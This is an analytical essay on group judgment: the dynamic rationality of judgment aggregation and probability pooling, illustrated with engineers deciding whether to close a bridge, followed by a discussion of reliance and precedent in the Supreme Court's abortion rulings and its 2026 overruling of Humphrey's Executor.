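Dietrich and List (2024), in *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation*, apply this idea to groups that vote. They require three things of a method of revision:

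- Whoever learns a judgment accepts it.
- Whoever already accepted it changes nothing.
- Whoever had a consistent view on every question before learning it still has one afterwards.

The first two conditions are much weaker than those of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. The third is stronger, because their older theory allows someone who started with an answer to every question to end up undecided about some.

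Suppose the engineers consider another bridge and agree that its cable is sound. An inspector then reports that the cable is corroded. The table shows the engineers' views before and after they read the report.

| | p (before) | If p then q (before) | q (before) | p (after) | If p then q (after) | q (after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
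| C | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

"If p then q" here means that corrosion would be reason enough to close the bridge. A rejects that, but she wants to close the bridge anyway because she thinks its foundations are sinking. (In textbook logic an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its first part is false, so nobody who thought the cable sound could reject it. Dietrich and List consider that reading less realistic, and they show that other linked judgments raise the same problem within textbook logic.)

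A and C have to change only their answer on p. B has to change a second answer, because she can't accept p and "if p then q" while rejecting q. She could give up either of her other two answers, but Dietrich and List assume that people in her position change their minds about q. So if the engineers vote after reading the report, A and B form a majority for closing the bridge.

If the engineers vote before the report arrives, they reject all three judgments. The committee then has to revise its own record. It accepts p, which is consistent with its other two answers, so it changes nothing else and the bridge stays open. The engineers have the same opinions and receive the same report in both cases, but the verdict depends on whether they vote before or after they read it.

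A group is dynamically rational if this can't happen. In symbols, let J₁, …, Jₙ be the members' sets of judgments, let F be the voting rule, and let J|p be the result of revising J after learning p. Then dynamic rationality requires that

F(J₁|p, …, Jₙ|p) = F(J₁, …, Jₙ)|p

whenever the rule applies to the votes on both sides.

The bridge example depends on how B breaks her tie. If she gave up "if p then q" instead of changing her mind about q, both procedures would keep the bridge open, but they would then disagree for other votes. Suppose all three engineers reject p, A accepts both "if p then q" and q, B accepts only "if p then q", and C accepts only q. If they vote before the report, the committee accepts "if p then q" and has no reason to give it up. If they vote after the report, B has given up "if p then q", and the committee rejects it by two to one.

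### The impossibility theorem

Dietrich and List prove that this is a general problem. Their theorem applies whenever the questions include at least three judgments that conflict jointly although any smaller number of them would be consistent, as p, "if p then q" and not-q do. No voting rule is then dynamically rational, under any method of revision that meets the three requirements above, if it satisfies all of these conditions:

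- *Universal domain.* The rule works for every combination of consistent and complete views that the members might hold.
- *Non-imposition.* The outcome is not the same whatever the members' views are.
- *Monotonicity.* If the group accepts a judgment, extra support for that judgment can't make the group drop it.
- *Non-oligarchy.* There is no fixed set of members such that the group accepts exactly the judgments on which they all agree. This excludes dictatorship, where the set has one member, and also the unanimity rule, where it contains everybody.
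- *Systematicity.* The group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

Majority voting satisfies all five, and so does every rule that accepts a judgment when it receives a fixed number of votes, if that number is short of unanimity. Raising the threshold from a majority to three-quarters would therefore not help.

The theorem does not assume that the group's judgments are consistent. If Dietrich and List also require the judgments to be consistent and complete, then for nearly all standard sets of linked questions, including the engineers' three, the only systematic rules left are those that let one member decide everything.

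Giving up any one of the conditions makes dynamic rationality possible, but mostly through rules that nobody would adopt. Without monotonicity, for example, a group could, for some sets of questions, accept a judgment whenever an odd number of its members do. Giving up universal domain is more useful. If more than half of the members hold exactly the same views on every question, majority voting adopts those views. These members also revise their views in the same way, so the group reaches the same judgments whether it votes before or after the news.

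One response is that a group should pick a time to vote. It could vote once and afterwards revise only its own record, or it could wait until all the information is in. Dietrich and List object that the first option stops the group from responding to what its members now think, and the second leaves it with no judgments to act on in the meantime. New information also keeps arriving, so any choice of date is somewhat arbitrary, and whoever controls the date can influence the result. For example, an engineer who wants the second bridge to stay open has reason to press for a vote before the inspector reports. So a committee that votes just before it expects important news has good reason to vote again once the news arrives, instead of only revising its record.

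### Voting only on premises

The most practical way out is to give up systematicity. The group decides in advance which questions are premises, votes only on those and derives its conclusions from the results. When it learns something, it revises its answers to the premises one by one and then derives the conclusions again. Dietrich and List prove that a group that votes and revises this way is dynamically rational under two conditions. The group must accept any unanimous answer to a premise, and learning the same thing twice must have no more effect than learning it once.

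This works because news can affect the answers on a premise in only two ways. It can leave them unchanged, so the vote on that premise is the same before and after the news. Or it can force a particular answer, which every member then gives and the group adopts under either procedure. The condition about learning something twice excludes a third possibility, in which news reverses every answer. Since the group accepts the same premises under both procedures, it reaches the same conclusions.

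For the second bridge, p and "if p then q" are not enough as premises. If the committee accepts p and rejects "if p then q", nothing follows about whether the bridge must close, because A might be right about the foundations. The committee could fill this gap with another premise, whether there is some other sufficient reason to close the bridge. After the inspector's report, the engineers' views would be:

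| | Corroded? | Corrosion enough? | Another reason? | Must close? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | Yes | No | No | No |
| Derived from votes on premises | Yes | No | No | No |

When the committee votes on premises, it keeps the bridge open whether it votes before or after the report, so the timing doesn't matter. But voting on premises can still overrule a majority on the conclusion. Here A and B both want to close the bridge, each for a reason that the other two members reject.

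Dietrich and List acknowledge another drawback. A group that revises only its premises may fail to accept a conclusion it has learned directly. Suppose a load test shows that the bridge must close but not why. The test doesn't bear on any single premise, so the committee would keep its premises and still conclude from them that the bridge can stay open, even though all three engineers would know this was false.

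The committee should not follow its procedure here. It knows the cable is corroded, so if the bridge must close, either corrosion is enough reason or there is another one, and the committee has wrongly rejected at least one of these claims. It should reopen both questions and let the engineers vote again. A and B already think the bridge must close, so only C has to change her mind. Whichever reason she accepts will then have a majority, and the committee will derive the right answer. A committee that votes on premises therefore also needs a rule that strong evidence against a conclusion reopens the premises behind it.

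### Estimates and probabilities

The order in which a group settles questions can also matter when it estimates quantities instead of answering yes or no. Dietrich and List describe three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. The median estimates are 106,000 euros, 26 million workers and 2,900 billion euros. But 106,000 times 26 million is only 2,756 billion. If the panel settles output per worker and employment first, it must put GDP at 2,756 billion. If it settles GDP and employment first, it must raise output per worker to about 111,500 euros.

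Groups have a better chance of making the timing of new information irrelevant if they use probabilities. In *Consensus in Motion*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025) consider a group that averages its members' probabilities. When a member learns a, she updates by Bayes' rule, dividing her old probability for "a and b" by her old probability for a to get her new probability for b. They prove that the group gets the same result whether it averages before or after updating, if all members initially gave a the same probability. They call the claims to which all members give the same probability the common ground.

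In their example, a is the claim that an aging population is straining health care and pensions, and b is the claim that the country needs new policies to attract skilled immigrants. All three members give a probability of 0.7 to a.

| | a and b | b after learning a |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.6 | 0.857 |
| Member 2 | 0.5 | 0.714 |
| Member 3 | 0.3 | 0.429 |
| Average | 0.467 | 0.667 |

Averaging the updated probabilities gives 0.667. Averaging first and then updating gives 0.467 divided by 0.7, which is also 0.667. The results match because everyone divides by the same number. The members still agree on the rest of the common ground afterwards, so the group can learn something else from it. In the example, the group next learns that tax revenue is not sufficient to meet the costs of aging, and its probability for b rises to 0.75 whether it averages or updates first.

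Updating first and averaging first can give different results when members disagree about how likely the news was. Suppose one member assigns a probability of 0.8 to a and thinks b would be 90% likely if a were true, while another assigns 0.2 to a and thinks b would be only 10% likely if a were true. If they learn that a is true and update before averaging, their average probability for b is 0.5. If they average first, the group assigns 0.5 to a and 0.37 to "a and b", so its updated probability for b is 0.74. Averaging first gives more influence to the member who expected the news, which may be an advantage because she made the better forecast.

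*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) defends a related view. It proves that, with at least four possible states of the world, dictatorship is the only rule in the class it considers that makes the order of updating and pooling irrelevant. The paper then relaxes the demand that order be irrelevant, and does not treat averaging's failure to meet it as a flaw. A well-known alternative to ordinary averaging takes the geometric mean of the probabilities that members give to each possible state and rescales the results to sum to one. In the example with two members, this gives 0.5 whether updating or pooling comes first. But the group's probability for a claim then depends on more than the members' probabilities for that claim.

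Gordienko and colleagues suggest that the impossibility for yes-or-no judgments arises because members start out with different degrees of confidence. In the second bridge case, all three engineers rejected p before they read the report, so giving the same answer is not enough to avoid the impossibility. The engineers may have differed in how sure they were, which a yes-or-no vote does not record. Exact agreement on probabilities is a demanding condition, and most news that divides a committee will fall outside its common ground.

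### What the minutes need to show

A group therefore needs a record of which of its judgments are premises and which it derived from them. Suppose the minutes on the second bridge record only that the cable is sound, that corrosion would not be enough to close the bridge, and that the bridge can stay open. When the inspector reports corrosion, a new member can't tell how to treat the judgment that the bridge can stay open. If the committee derived that judgment from its premises, it has no independent support, and the committee should derive it again from the corrected premises. If the engineers voted on it directly, it may rest on evidence that the report doesn't affect.

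The same information matters when somebody challenges a premise. A judgment that the committee voted on separately can count as evidence against a conflicting premise, but a derived judgment can't count as evidence for the premises it came from. Members can easily make this mistake once they have forgotten that the judgment was derived.

The minutes should also record the overruled votes and the order in which the committee took the questions. Without them, nobody can later work out whether another order would have led to a different answer. The committee should decide which questions are premises before it counts any votes. Otherwise, an engineer who already knew the votes could determine the result by choosing the premises. For the first bridge, if the premises are p and "if p then q", the committee closes the bridge, but if they are p and q, it keeps the bridge open.

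## Abortion rulings from Roe to Dobbs

People can come to depend on a group's judgment in ways that its records of the decision don't show. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court kept the core of its earlier abortion ruling, *Roe v. Wade* (1973), partly because people had organized their lives around it. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), a majority overruled both decisions and held that this kind of reliance did not count. Both sides accepted that reliance matters, but they disagreed about what qualifies as reliance and how much it can justify.

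### Settled, or settled right

The best-known defense of leaving the law settled comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Burnet v. Coronado Oil & Gas Co* (1932). The majority exempted an oil company from federal tax on income from land it leased from Oklahoma, because a ruling from ten years earlier required this. Brandeis wrote that in most matters it is more important that a rule be settled "than that it be settled right", but he wanted the Court to overrule the earlier case.

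Brandeis thought a court could usually leave a serious mistake alone if a legislature could correct it. Congress can pass a new statute if the Court misreads an old one, but correcting a misreading of the Constitution takes an amendment, and Brandeis counted only two amendments that had ever undone one of the Court's decisions. One of them, which allowed a federal income tax, took eighteen years of agitation. He also pointed out that many constitutional rulings depend on facts, such as whether a tax interferes with a state's work. The earlier judges may have had poor evidence, or conditions may have changed since.

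Brandeis contrasted his own court with England's, which followed its precedents strictly and could leave Parliament to correct any error. But the House of Lords, then England's highest court, was bound by its own decisions only until July 1966, when it announced that it would treat them as normally binding but depart from one "when it appears right to do so" (House of Lords, 1966). The judges promised to bear in mind the danger of retrospectively disturbing the basis of contracts, property settlements and fiscal arrangements, and the special need for certainty in the criminal law.

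In all these areas people act on a rule and can't easily undo their actions. A family may have put its house in trust because of how the courts read a tax law, and someone who did what the courts had called lawful could go to prison if the courts later ruled otherwise. The judges did not say they would never overrule a decision in these areas. They worried that a new ruling on contracts, property or taxes would change the legal effect of past transactions. A ruling that applied only to future transactions would avoid that problem.

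### How the Court kept Roe

In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the Court held that the Constitution protects a right to abortion. It set different rules for each trimester of pregnancy and barred states from prohibiting abortion before viability, when a fetus can survive outside the womb, then about 28 weeks into pregnancy. Over the next two decades, the federal government asked the Court six times to overrule *Roe*. The sixth request came in *Casey*, a challenge to a Pennsylvania law that imposed a 24-hour waiting period and required most married women to notify their husbands.

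Three justices wrote the main opinion together, and two more joined its discussion of precedent. The three acknowledged that some of them might have reservations about *Roe*. They compared the costs of reaffirming and overruling it by asking four questions:

- *Had the rule proved unworkable?* They thought not, because viability set a simple limit on what states could do.
- *Had people relied on it, so that overruling it would cause special hardship?* They thought so.
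- *Had the law developed in a way that left the rule a remnant of an abandoned doctrine?* They found no such development.
- *Had the facts changed, or come to look different, so that the rule had lost its justification?* Better care for premature babies had made viability earlier. The justices thought this changed when the limit fell, but not the reason for having it.

They also argued that because *Roe* was so controversial, overruling it without a compelling new reason would damage the Court's reputation by making the public think the Court had surrendered to political pressure.

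The justices reopened *Roe*, confirmed its central judgment and narrowed the rest. They dropped the trimester rules and allowed states to regulate abortion before viability as long as the regulations did not impose an "undue burden", meaning a substantial obstacle for a woman seeking an abortion. Under this test they upheld the waiting period and struck down the rule requiring a wife to notify her husband. The argument from reliance fits this result fairly well, since people may have planned around the availability of abortion but few can have planned around the trimester rules.

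### How the Court overruled it

Mississippi later banned most abortions after 15 weeks, well before viability. Five justices used the challenge to this law to overrule both *Roe* and *Casey*. Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion in *Dobbs* gives five factors:

- *The nature of the error.* *Roe* took a profound moral question away from voters, and those who lost could not win it back through elections.
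- *The quality of the reasoning.* Neither side in *Roe* had proposed the trimester rules or the viability line, and the Court never properly explained why a state's interest in fetal life becomes compelling at viability. The line also depends on medical care, so a fetus of 24 weeks may be viable near an advanced hospital but not in a remote area.
- *Workability.* Judges could not agree on which burdens were "undue". In *Casey* itself, Justice John Paul Stevens applied the same test to the waiting period and reached the opposite result.
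- *The effect on other areas of law.* In abortion cases the Court had bent its ordinary rules, for example on who may sue on someone else's behalf.
- *Reliance.* The majority found none of the concrete kind.

Workability and reliance are on both lists, but the justices tested the workability of different rules. In *Casey* they looked at the viability limit, and in *Dobbs* mainly at the undue-burden test that *Casey* had introduced. Confusion about that test is a good reason to replace it but a much weaker reason to abolish the right to abortion, because the viability limit was easy to apply to a ban at 15 weeks.

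The justices in *Casey* looked for changes since *Roe* was decided in 1973, while the majority in *Dobbs* asked whether *Roe* had been sound in the first place. The majority argued that a court that waits for changes will protect plain mistakes. In 1940 the Court allowed schools to make children salute the flag against their religious beliefs, and in 1943 it overruled itself, although nothing had changed except its view of the question. The majority's objection is strong, because a group that discovers it was wrong from the start has no reason to wait for the world to change.

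But the *Dobbs* list has the opposite weakness, because its first two factors will seldom restrain judges who are convinced that a precedent is wrong. Such judges will usually also think that the error is serious and the reasoning poor. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, proposed a stricter test in a separate opinion. Under his test, the Court may overrule a constitutional precedent only if the precedent is egregiously wrong, it has caused significant harm, and overruling it would not unduly upset legitimate reliance interests. The reliance condition is the most useful restraint, because a judge who believes that a precedent is egregiously wrong can still find that this condition is not met.

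### Two accounts of reliance

In *Casey* the justices wrote that for two decades people had "organized intimate relationships" and made choices about their place in society on the assumption that abortion would be available if contraception failed. They added that control over reproduction had helped women take an equal part in economic and social life. They admitted that nobody could measure this reliance exactly.

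The majority in *Dobbs* replied that reliance counts when it is concrete, as it is when people buy property or sign contracts, because these require precise planning. It said the justices in *Casey* had conceded that abortion is generally a response to something unplanned, and that people could adjust their reproductive plans almost at once if a state banned abortion.

Justices Stephen Breyer, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan dissented jointly and blamed the result on the change in the Court's membership. They correctly pointed out that the supposed concession comes from a passage in which the justices in *Casey* described an argument in order to reject it. They also objected that the only case the majority cited for requiring concrete reliance had discounted only reliance on rules of procedure and evidence, which do not guide how people live.

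The point about planning is weak even without the misreading. House fires are unplanned, but people buy houses on the assumption that they can insure them, and most never make a claim. Similarly, a woman might begin a long professional training because abortion would be available if contraception failed, and never need one. The dissenters noted that 45 percent of pregnancies in the United States are unplanned and that about a quarter of American women will have an abortion before they are 45. Some women also can't adjust at once, including those who are already pregnant and those who become pregnant through rape, for which Mississippi's law made no exception.

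The majority had a better argument about what judges can know. A court can read a contract and see what a company stands to lose, but it can't observe the career a woman would have chosen if *Roe* had never existed. The parties gave conflicting accounts of how abortion rights had affected women's lives, and the majority thought the Court had neither the authority nor the expertise to decide between them. The dissenters cited a brief by economists who reported large effects on women's education, employment and earnings. This evidence helps the dissenters' case because researchers can estimate an effect across a population even when they can't trace it in one person's life. But such estimates measure the benefit of access to abortion, which a woman can gain without having planned around the right.

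Kavanaugh objected that if broad social reliance protects a precedent, it should have protected *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 ruling that allowed racial segregation, because an entire region had organized itself around it. The Court abandoned *Plessy* anyway. It also abandoned rulings that struck down labor laws, although businesses and workers had relied on them, and its precedent against a right to same-sex marriage, although much of tax and family law assumed that marriage was between a man and a woman.

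A defender of *Casey* can reply that people did rely on segregation but that their reliance deserved no weight, because they were relying on the power to wrong others. This seems right, but opponents of abortion would say something similar about *Roe*. To decide how much weight women's plans deserved, a judge may therefore need a view on the moral status of the fetus, which is much of what the two sides disagreed about. Reliance is supposed to be a reason for a group to keep a judgment whether or not it was correct, but in this case it can't be entirely separated from the merits.

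The majority also observed that women could defend their interests at the polls. In 2020 they made up about 51.5 percent of Mississippi's population and 55.5 percent of its voters. Brandeis's argument supports the majority, because a legislature can restore a right to abortion by passing a law, while opponents of *Roe* had to amend the Constitution or persuade the Court to change its mind. But women who relied on *Roe* had counted on having the right without first winning an election.

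### Counting money or counting lives

Two law review notes from 2026 criticize the Court's handling of reliance and propose opposite remedies. Brian Roberts (2026), in *In Search of Lost Reliance*, argues that judges can easily manipulate claims about intangible reliance to reach the result they want. Roberts would therefore have the Court count only tangible reliance, such as spending money or committing resources based on a precedent. If a majority thinks a precedent is an impermissible reading of the law, it should presume that it must overrule the precedent and treat tangible reliance as a reason to hesitate.

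The main example is baseball's antitrust exemption. In 1922 the Court held that professional baseball leagues had not broken the antitrust laws, because their teams' travel between states was only incidental to the games. It later refused to give boxing and football the same exemption but kept baseball's, largely because the leagues had invested for decades on the assumption that they were exempt. Brian Roberts compares this to contract law, where a person who has reasonably acted on a promise can sometimes claim relief, but merely psychological reliance is not enough.

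The Court kept baseball's exemption partly because of reliance, but also because Congress could end it, which is Brandeis's reason for deferring. Spending is also a poor measure of what people have at stake. Brian Roberts concedes that most individuals will never incur costs on the scale of a large corporation's. The dissenters in *Dobbs* noted that nearly half of the women who seek abortions live below the poverty line, and that women with money could still travel to another state. A test based on spending might therefore rank poor women's reliance lowest, even though they had the most to lose.

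Such a test would not clearly favor the majority in *Dobbs* either. Brian Roberts mentions that an abortion clinic can point to its start-up and operating costs. The clinic that challenged Mississippi's law had presumably spent money on the assumption that abortion would stay legal, yet the majority never mentions this when it discusses reliance.

Rochelle Hestnas takes the other side in *The Role of Reliance in Stare Decisis Doctrine*, which Legal Theory Blog covers in *Hestnas on Reliance in Stare Decisis Doctrine* (2026). Hestnas argues that when a precedent concerns individual rights, the Court should recognize psychological and diffuse reliance. Diffuse reliance extends beyond those who hold the right, and might include a woman's partner or employer. Hestnas draws on Ronald Dworkin's theory of integrity, interpreting it to require a good-faith inquiry into how access to a right may have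 changed people and society.

Hestnas also wants the Court to weigh the value of the conduct people had planned and to state its conclusion openly. Otherwise judges can hide a moral judgment behind a finding that nobody relied on the precedent. This answers Kavanaugh's examples well, because the Court could say that many people had relied on segregation and that their plans deserved no protection. In *Dobbs* it would have had to say what it thought women's plans were worth, instead of calling their reliance intangible.

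The majority would object that judges should leave exactly this kind of question to legislatures. But overruling a precedent while refusing to weigh an interest has the same practical effect as giving that interest no weight. A more serious difficulty is that almost every long-standing ruling has changed how some people think and live. If all of this counts as reliance, there is some reason to keep nearly every old precedent, and as Hestnas accepts, they can't all stand. On this account, integrity is a procedural requirement, and two judges could both meet it honestly and still disagree about how much weight the reliance deserves.

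### Was it reasonable to rely on Roe?

Both proposals face the circularity described earlier, since reliance deserves protection only if people could reasonably expect the judgment to stand. Kozel (2013) argues in *Precedent and Reliance* that because American courts openly describe following precedent as a flexible policy, people who do nothing to guard against a reversal may have no claim when one comes. Many warnings preceded *Roe*'s reversal. The government had asked for it six times, journalists were predicting it by 2018, and a draft of the *Dobbs* opinion leaked in May 2022.

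If such warnings defeated a claim of reliance, opponents could weaken any precedent just by campaigning against it. Their campaign would lead people to expect the Court to overrule the precedent, which would make relying on it less reasonable and overruling it easier. A court could also defeat claims of reliance by announcing that it would no longer consider them. Brian Roberts suggests that if the Court signals that it will consider only tangible reliance, the public will be on notice that other kinds no longer count. But the Court could give the same notice about tangible reliance, so notice alone can't show which kinds deserve protection.

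People can reasonably rely on a judgment without being certain that it will last. Suppose a woman who began medical training in 2015 thought there was a one-in-five chance that *Roe* would fall before she finished. She still had to assume something about the law, and it was sensible to assume that the law in force would remain. The risk may weaken her claim to have her reliance considered, but it doesn't remove it. The House of Lords seems to have taken a similar view in 1966, when it warned that it might depart from its precedents and, in the same statement, undertook to consider those who had made contracts based on them.

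People's ability to protect themselves against a change in the law also matters. A company can cover such a change with a clause in a contract, but a woman who feared that her state would ban abortion could do little except move to a state that would not, and many women could not afford to move.

In a passage that the *Dobbs* dissenters quote, the justices in *Casey* described the Court's commitment to *Roe* as a "promise of constancy" that binds the Court until its understanding of the issue changes fundamentally. A promise lets people predict what the Court will do and also gives them a right to hold the Court to it. The *Dobbs* majority answered that the Court had no authority to exempt a mistaken ruling from later review, because its job is to judge what the law means. The majority's answer seems right, because a ruling on what the law means is a judgment and not a promise. But a group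 that has encouraged people to depend on its judgment can still owe them something when it changes its mind.

### Keeping the error or easing the change

A group can correct a mistaken judgment and still help the people who relied on it by giving them advance warning, time to adjust or money. Reliance on *Roe* might therefore have been a reason to change the law gradually rather than to keep it. Kozel proposes that courts pay less attention to past reliance and more to the disruption a change will cause, but accepts that this may neglect fairness.

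It is therefore important to distinguish relying on a right from losing it. The dissenters wrote that young women would come of age with fewer rights than their mothers and grandmothers had. That is a grave loss if the Constitution protects those rights. But only people who had already made choices based on *Roe* can complain that the Court upset their plans. A girl who was three years old in 2022 had made no such choices, so her complaint is that the Court got the Constitution wrong.

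If *Roe* was mistaken, reliance alone could justify keeping it only for a time. But new people keep relying on a judgment for as long as it stands, so that period never ends. A group that wants to phase out a mistake therefore has to announce that it will do so, which discourages new reliance and lets people with existing plans adjust.

The Court did very little in *Dobbs* to protect people who had relied on *Roe*. Kavanaugh wrote that a state could not punish anyone for an abortion that took place before the ruling. That guards against the retrospective harm that worried the House of Lords, but it does nothing for people whose plans lay in the future. Delaying the ruling's effect by several months would have protected most women who were already pregnant. Protecting everyone who had chosen a career or a place to live in reliance on *Roe* would have required a delay of decades. For anyone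 who believes that abortion wrongly ends a life, delay also does harm. Money could have compensated a clinic for its building, but it is a poor remedy for a woman who has to carry a pregnancy to term against her will. Legislatures are also better placed than courts to design such measures and pay for them.

Chief Justice John Roberts proposed a fairly gradual change. He agreed that the Court should uphold Mississippi's 15-week limit and drop the viability line, but he would not have decided whether the Constitution protects any right to abortion. Women ordinarily discover a pregnancy by six weeks, so the 15-week limit would have left most of them about nine weeks to decide. Most plans that depended on access to abortion could have continued under that limit.

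The majority in *Dobbs* replied that neither side had asked for Roberts's solution and that he had given no constitutional basis for a right that lasts only long enough to offer a reasonable opportunity to choose. It also expected the turmoil to continue, because cases about earlier bans would soon arrive. Some turmoil might have been worth accepting to give people who had relied on *Roe* a few more years to adjust. But they could have used those years only if the Court had told them what was coming, and Roberts wanted to leave that question open.

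## Humphrey's Executor, 1935 to 2026

In *Dobbs*, Chief Justice John Roberts was the only justice who wanted to narrow *Roe* and leave for later whether to overrule it. The Court took that gradual approach with *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which let Congress limit the president's power to fire the heads of some federal agencies. The justices confined the ruling to fewer and fewer cases, then overruled it six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. Roberts wrote the majority opinion.

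A slow reversal gives people time to adjust. It also makes motives harder to judge, because justices who helped weaken a precedent can later cite its weakness as a reason to overrule it.

### The commissioner who would not resign

Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to stop companies from competing unfairly. It gave the five commissioners seven-year terms, allowed no more than three of them to come from one party, and let the president fire them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". One commissioner, the conservative former congressman William Humphrey, called the FTC "an instrument of oppression". President Franklin Roosevelt asked him to resign and, when he refused, fired him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for back pay.

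Justice Neil Gorsuch notes in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that Roosevelt had good reason to expect to win. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court had held that a president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, and its opinion suggested that he could fire any executive officer he had appointed. In 1935 the justices unanimously rejected that broader suggestion, holding that the FTC was different because it exercised "no part of the executive power". In their view, it assisted Congress by investigating and filling in the details of statutes, and it assisted the courts by hearing cases.

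### How the ruling shrank

| Year | Case | What the Court did | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | *Humphrey's Executor* | Upheld protection for FTC commissioners | 9–0 |
| 1958 | *Wiener* | Approved protection for a commission on war claims | 9–0 |
| 1988 | *Morrison* | Upheld protection for a prosecutor who investigated high officials | 7–1 |
| 2010 | *Free Enterprise Fund* | Rejected a second layer of protection inside an agency | 5–4 |
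| 2020 | *Seila Law* | Rejected protection for an agency's single director | 5–4 |
| 2026 | *Slaughter* | Overruled *Humphrey's Executor* | 6–3 |

In *Morrison*, the justices kept the result of the 1935 case but changed the reason for it. They acknowledged that the FTC's powers, even in 1935, would now count as at least partly executive. They asked instead whether a limit on firing would stop the president from doing his job. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote the opinion, and *A President Unbound*, a critique of the 2026 decision, points out that he was a staunch conservative.

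*Seila Law* concerned the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had one director instead of several commissioners. The Court announced a general rule that the president can fire executive officials at will, and treated the 1935 case as an exception. It could distinguish the two cases in the ordinary way by limiting the exception to agencies with several heads, since the FTC had five. But the Court also said that the exception covered only agencies with the modest powers described in 1935. That description never fitted the FTC, which could already investigate companies, make rules and bring enforcement actions. On this reading, Humphrey's executor should have lost his own case, so the Court had in effect overruled the precedent without saying so.

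In May 2025 the Court issued an emergency order that let President Donald Trump fire officials at other independent agencies while their lawsuits continued. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the three dissenters thought the majority was effectively overturning *Humphrey's Executor*. That September, the Supreme Court's emergency order in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025) allowed another dismissal to take effect and told both sides to argue whether *Humphrey's Executor* should be overruled.

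### What the justices said in 2026

The dismissed commissioner was Rebecca Slaughter, one of the FTC's two remaining Democrats. Trump fired both in March 2025. He said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of misconduct. The lower courts sided with Slaughter because of the 1935 decision.

The majority thought that decision was wrong from the start. It reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who answers to voters for how his subordinates use it, so he must be able to fire them. The majority relied heavily on a debate in 1789, when the first Congress accepted that the president could remove the heads of departments. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that Congress had decided only that he did not need the Senate's consent to remove them. The Constitution does not mention a general power to fire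 officials, and Congress has protected commissioners from dismissal since 1887.

The majority also argued that later cases had eroded the precedent. Since 1976, it said, the Court had treated law enforcement and rulemaking as executive work, so little remained of the idea that the FTC did neither. Sotomayor answered that none of these cases had removed the protection for agencies like the FTC. In *Seila Law*, Roberts and two other members of the 2026 majority had even suggested that Congress could fix the bureau's defect by giving it several heads, like the FTC.

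On reliance, the majority accepted that Congress may have counted on the ruling when it designed agencies. But it said Congress had used the ruling to take power for itself, and "no branch may rely on adverse possession", the doctrine under which a squatter can eventually own land. Sotomayor gave an unusually well-documented example of reliance. Within weeks of the 1935 decision, the House amended the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board to include the same protection, and cited the case in its report. She also argued that if reliance is illegitimate whenever the ruling behind it was wrong, it can never justify keeping a wrong ruling, the only kind that needs such a justification. She seems right. The majority would have done better to argue that an institution's interest in its own powers deserves less protection than a person's plans, though that would not have answered her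 point that businesses had also relied on independent agencies.

Gorsuch joined the majority but raised the concern that Congress may have given these agencies broad powers to write rules and decide disputes only because it believed the president would not control them. The president now does, and he can veto any bill that takes the powers back. In the terms used for the bridge committee, the Court withdrew a premise but left in place the conclusions Congress had drawn from it. Gorsuch wants the Court to address this by also limiting the powers Congress can give to agencies.

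### When the judges change

Republican presidents appointed all six justices in the majority, and Democratic presidents appointed all three dissenters. Trump had chosen three of the six, as Common Dreams noted when it reported the ruling. People For the American Way's *Trump Justices Again Cast Deciding Votes* (2025) had already concluded from the September order that Trump appointed three justices and they gave him what he wanted.

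But presidents look for judges who already hold the views they like, so new members can change a court's decisions even if no judge changes her mind. The power also belongs to "any president", as Smith (2026) stresses in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a commentary named after the case.

The positions the justices took before Trump could benefit are better evidence of their motives than their party is. The majority cites an opinion critical of *Humphrey's Executor* that Brett Kavanaugh wrote as an appeals judge in 2011, when Barack Obama was president. Five of the six justices in the 2026 majority also decided *Seila Law* in June 2020, when they could not know who would win that year's election. Seven months later, that decision gave Joe Biden control over a bureau director whom Trump had appointed. This makes it less likely that they adopted the principle as a favor to one president. The best test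 will come when a Democratic president fires Republican commissioners and the same justices have to decide whether to allow it.

It also matters whether a new argument persuades anyone who held the old view. Four justices from the *Myers* majority were still on the Court in 1935, and all four joined the opinion that rejected that decision's broad language. In 2026 the argument persuaded no Democratic appointee. Similarly, the rulings in the table that upheld protections were unanimous or nearly so, while every one that cut them back divided the Court.

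So the justices were probably sincere, not opportunistic, in reversing the precedent. But their sincerity is little evidence that they were right. If presidents pick judges partly for holding a view, a majority for that view mostly reflects who won elections and when seats fell vacant. The new majority's arguments may still be better than the old one's, but its votes are little extra evidence that they are.

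### Citing a weakness the Court created

The majority wrote that keeping *Humphrey's Executor* would mean departing "from almost every case on the subject we have decided since". Roberts had written the Court's opinions in two of those cases, *Free Enterprise Fund* and *Seila Law*.

Narrowing a precedent in steps before abandoning it is not improper if each step was justified when the Court took it. Courts have to decide the cases that people bring, and a principle that keeps failing to fit new cases may well be unsound. Narrowing also lets judges see what happens before they go further. But a majority could use the same steps to avoid defending the whole change at once. It could narrow the precedent while promising that the core was safe, and then argue that the core no longer fits the decisions that narrowed it.

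One way to tell these apart is to look only at the erosion that happened before Roberts joined the Court in 2005. There was a fair amount. By 1988 the Court had rejected the idea that the FTC exercised no executive power, and the justices who rejected it had no plan to overrule Humphrey's Executor, since the same opinion upheld a prosecutor's protection from removal. The Court had kept the result, though, even as the original reasoning eroded, and had extended it to new officials by votes of 9–0 and 7–1. The earlier cases therefore support the majority's criticism of the 1935 reasoning, but they do little to show that commissioners should lose their protection, so the majority needs its own reading of the Constitution to reach that conclusion.

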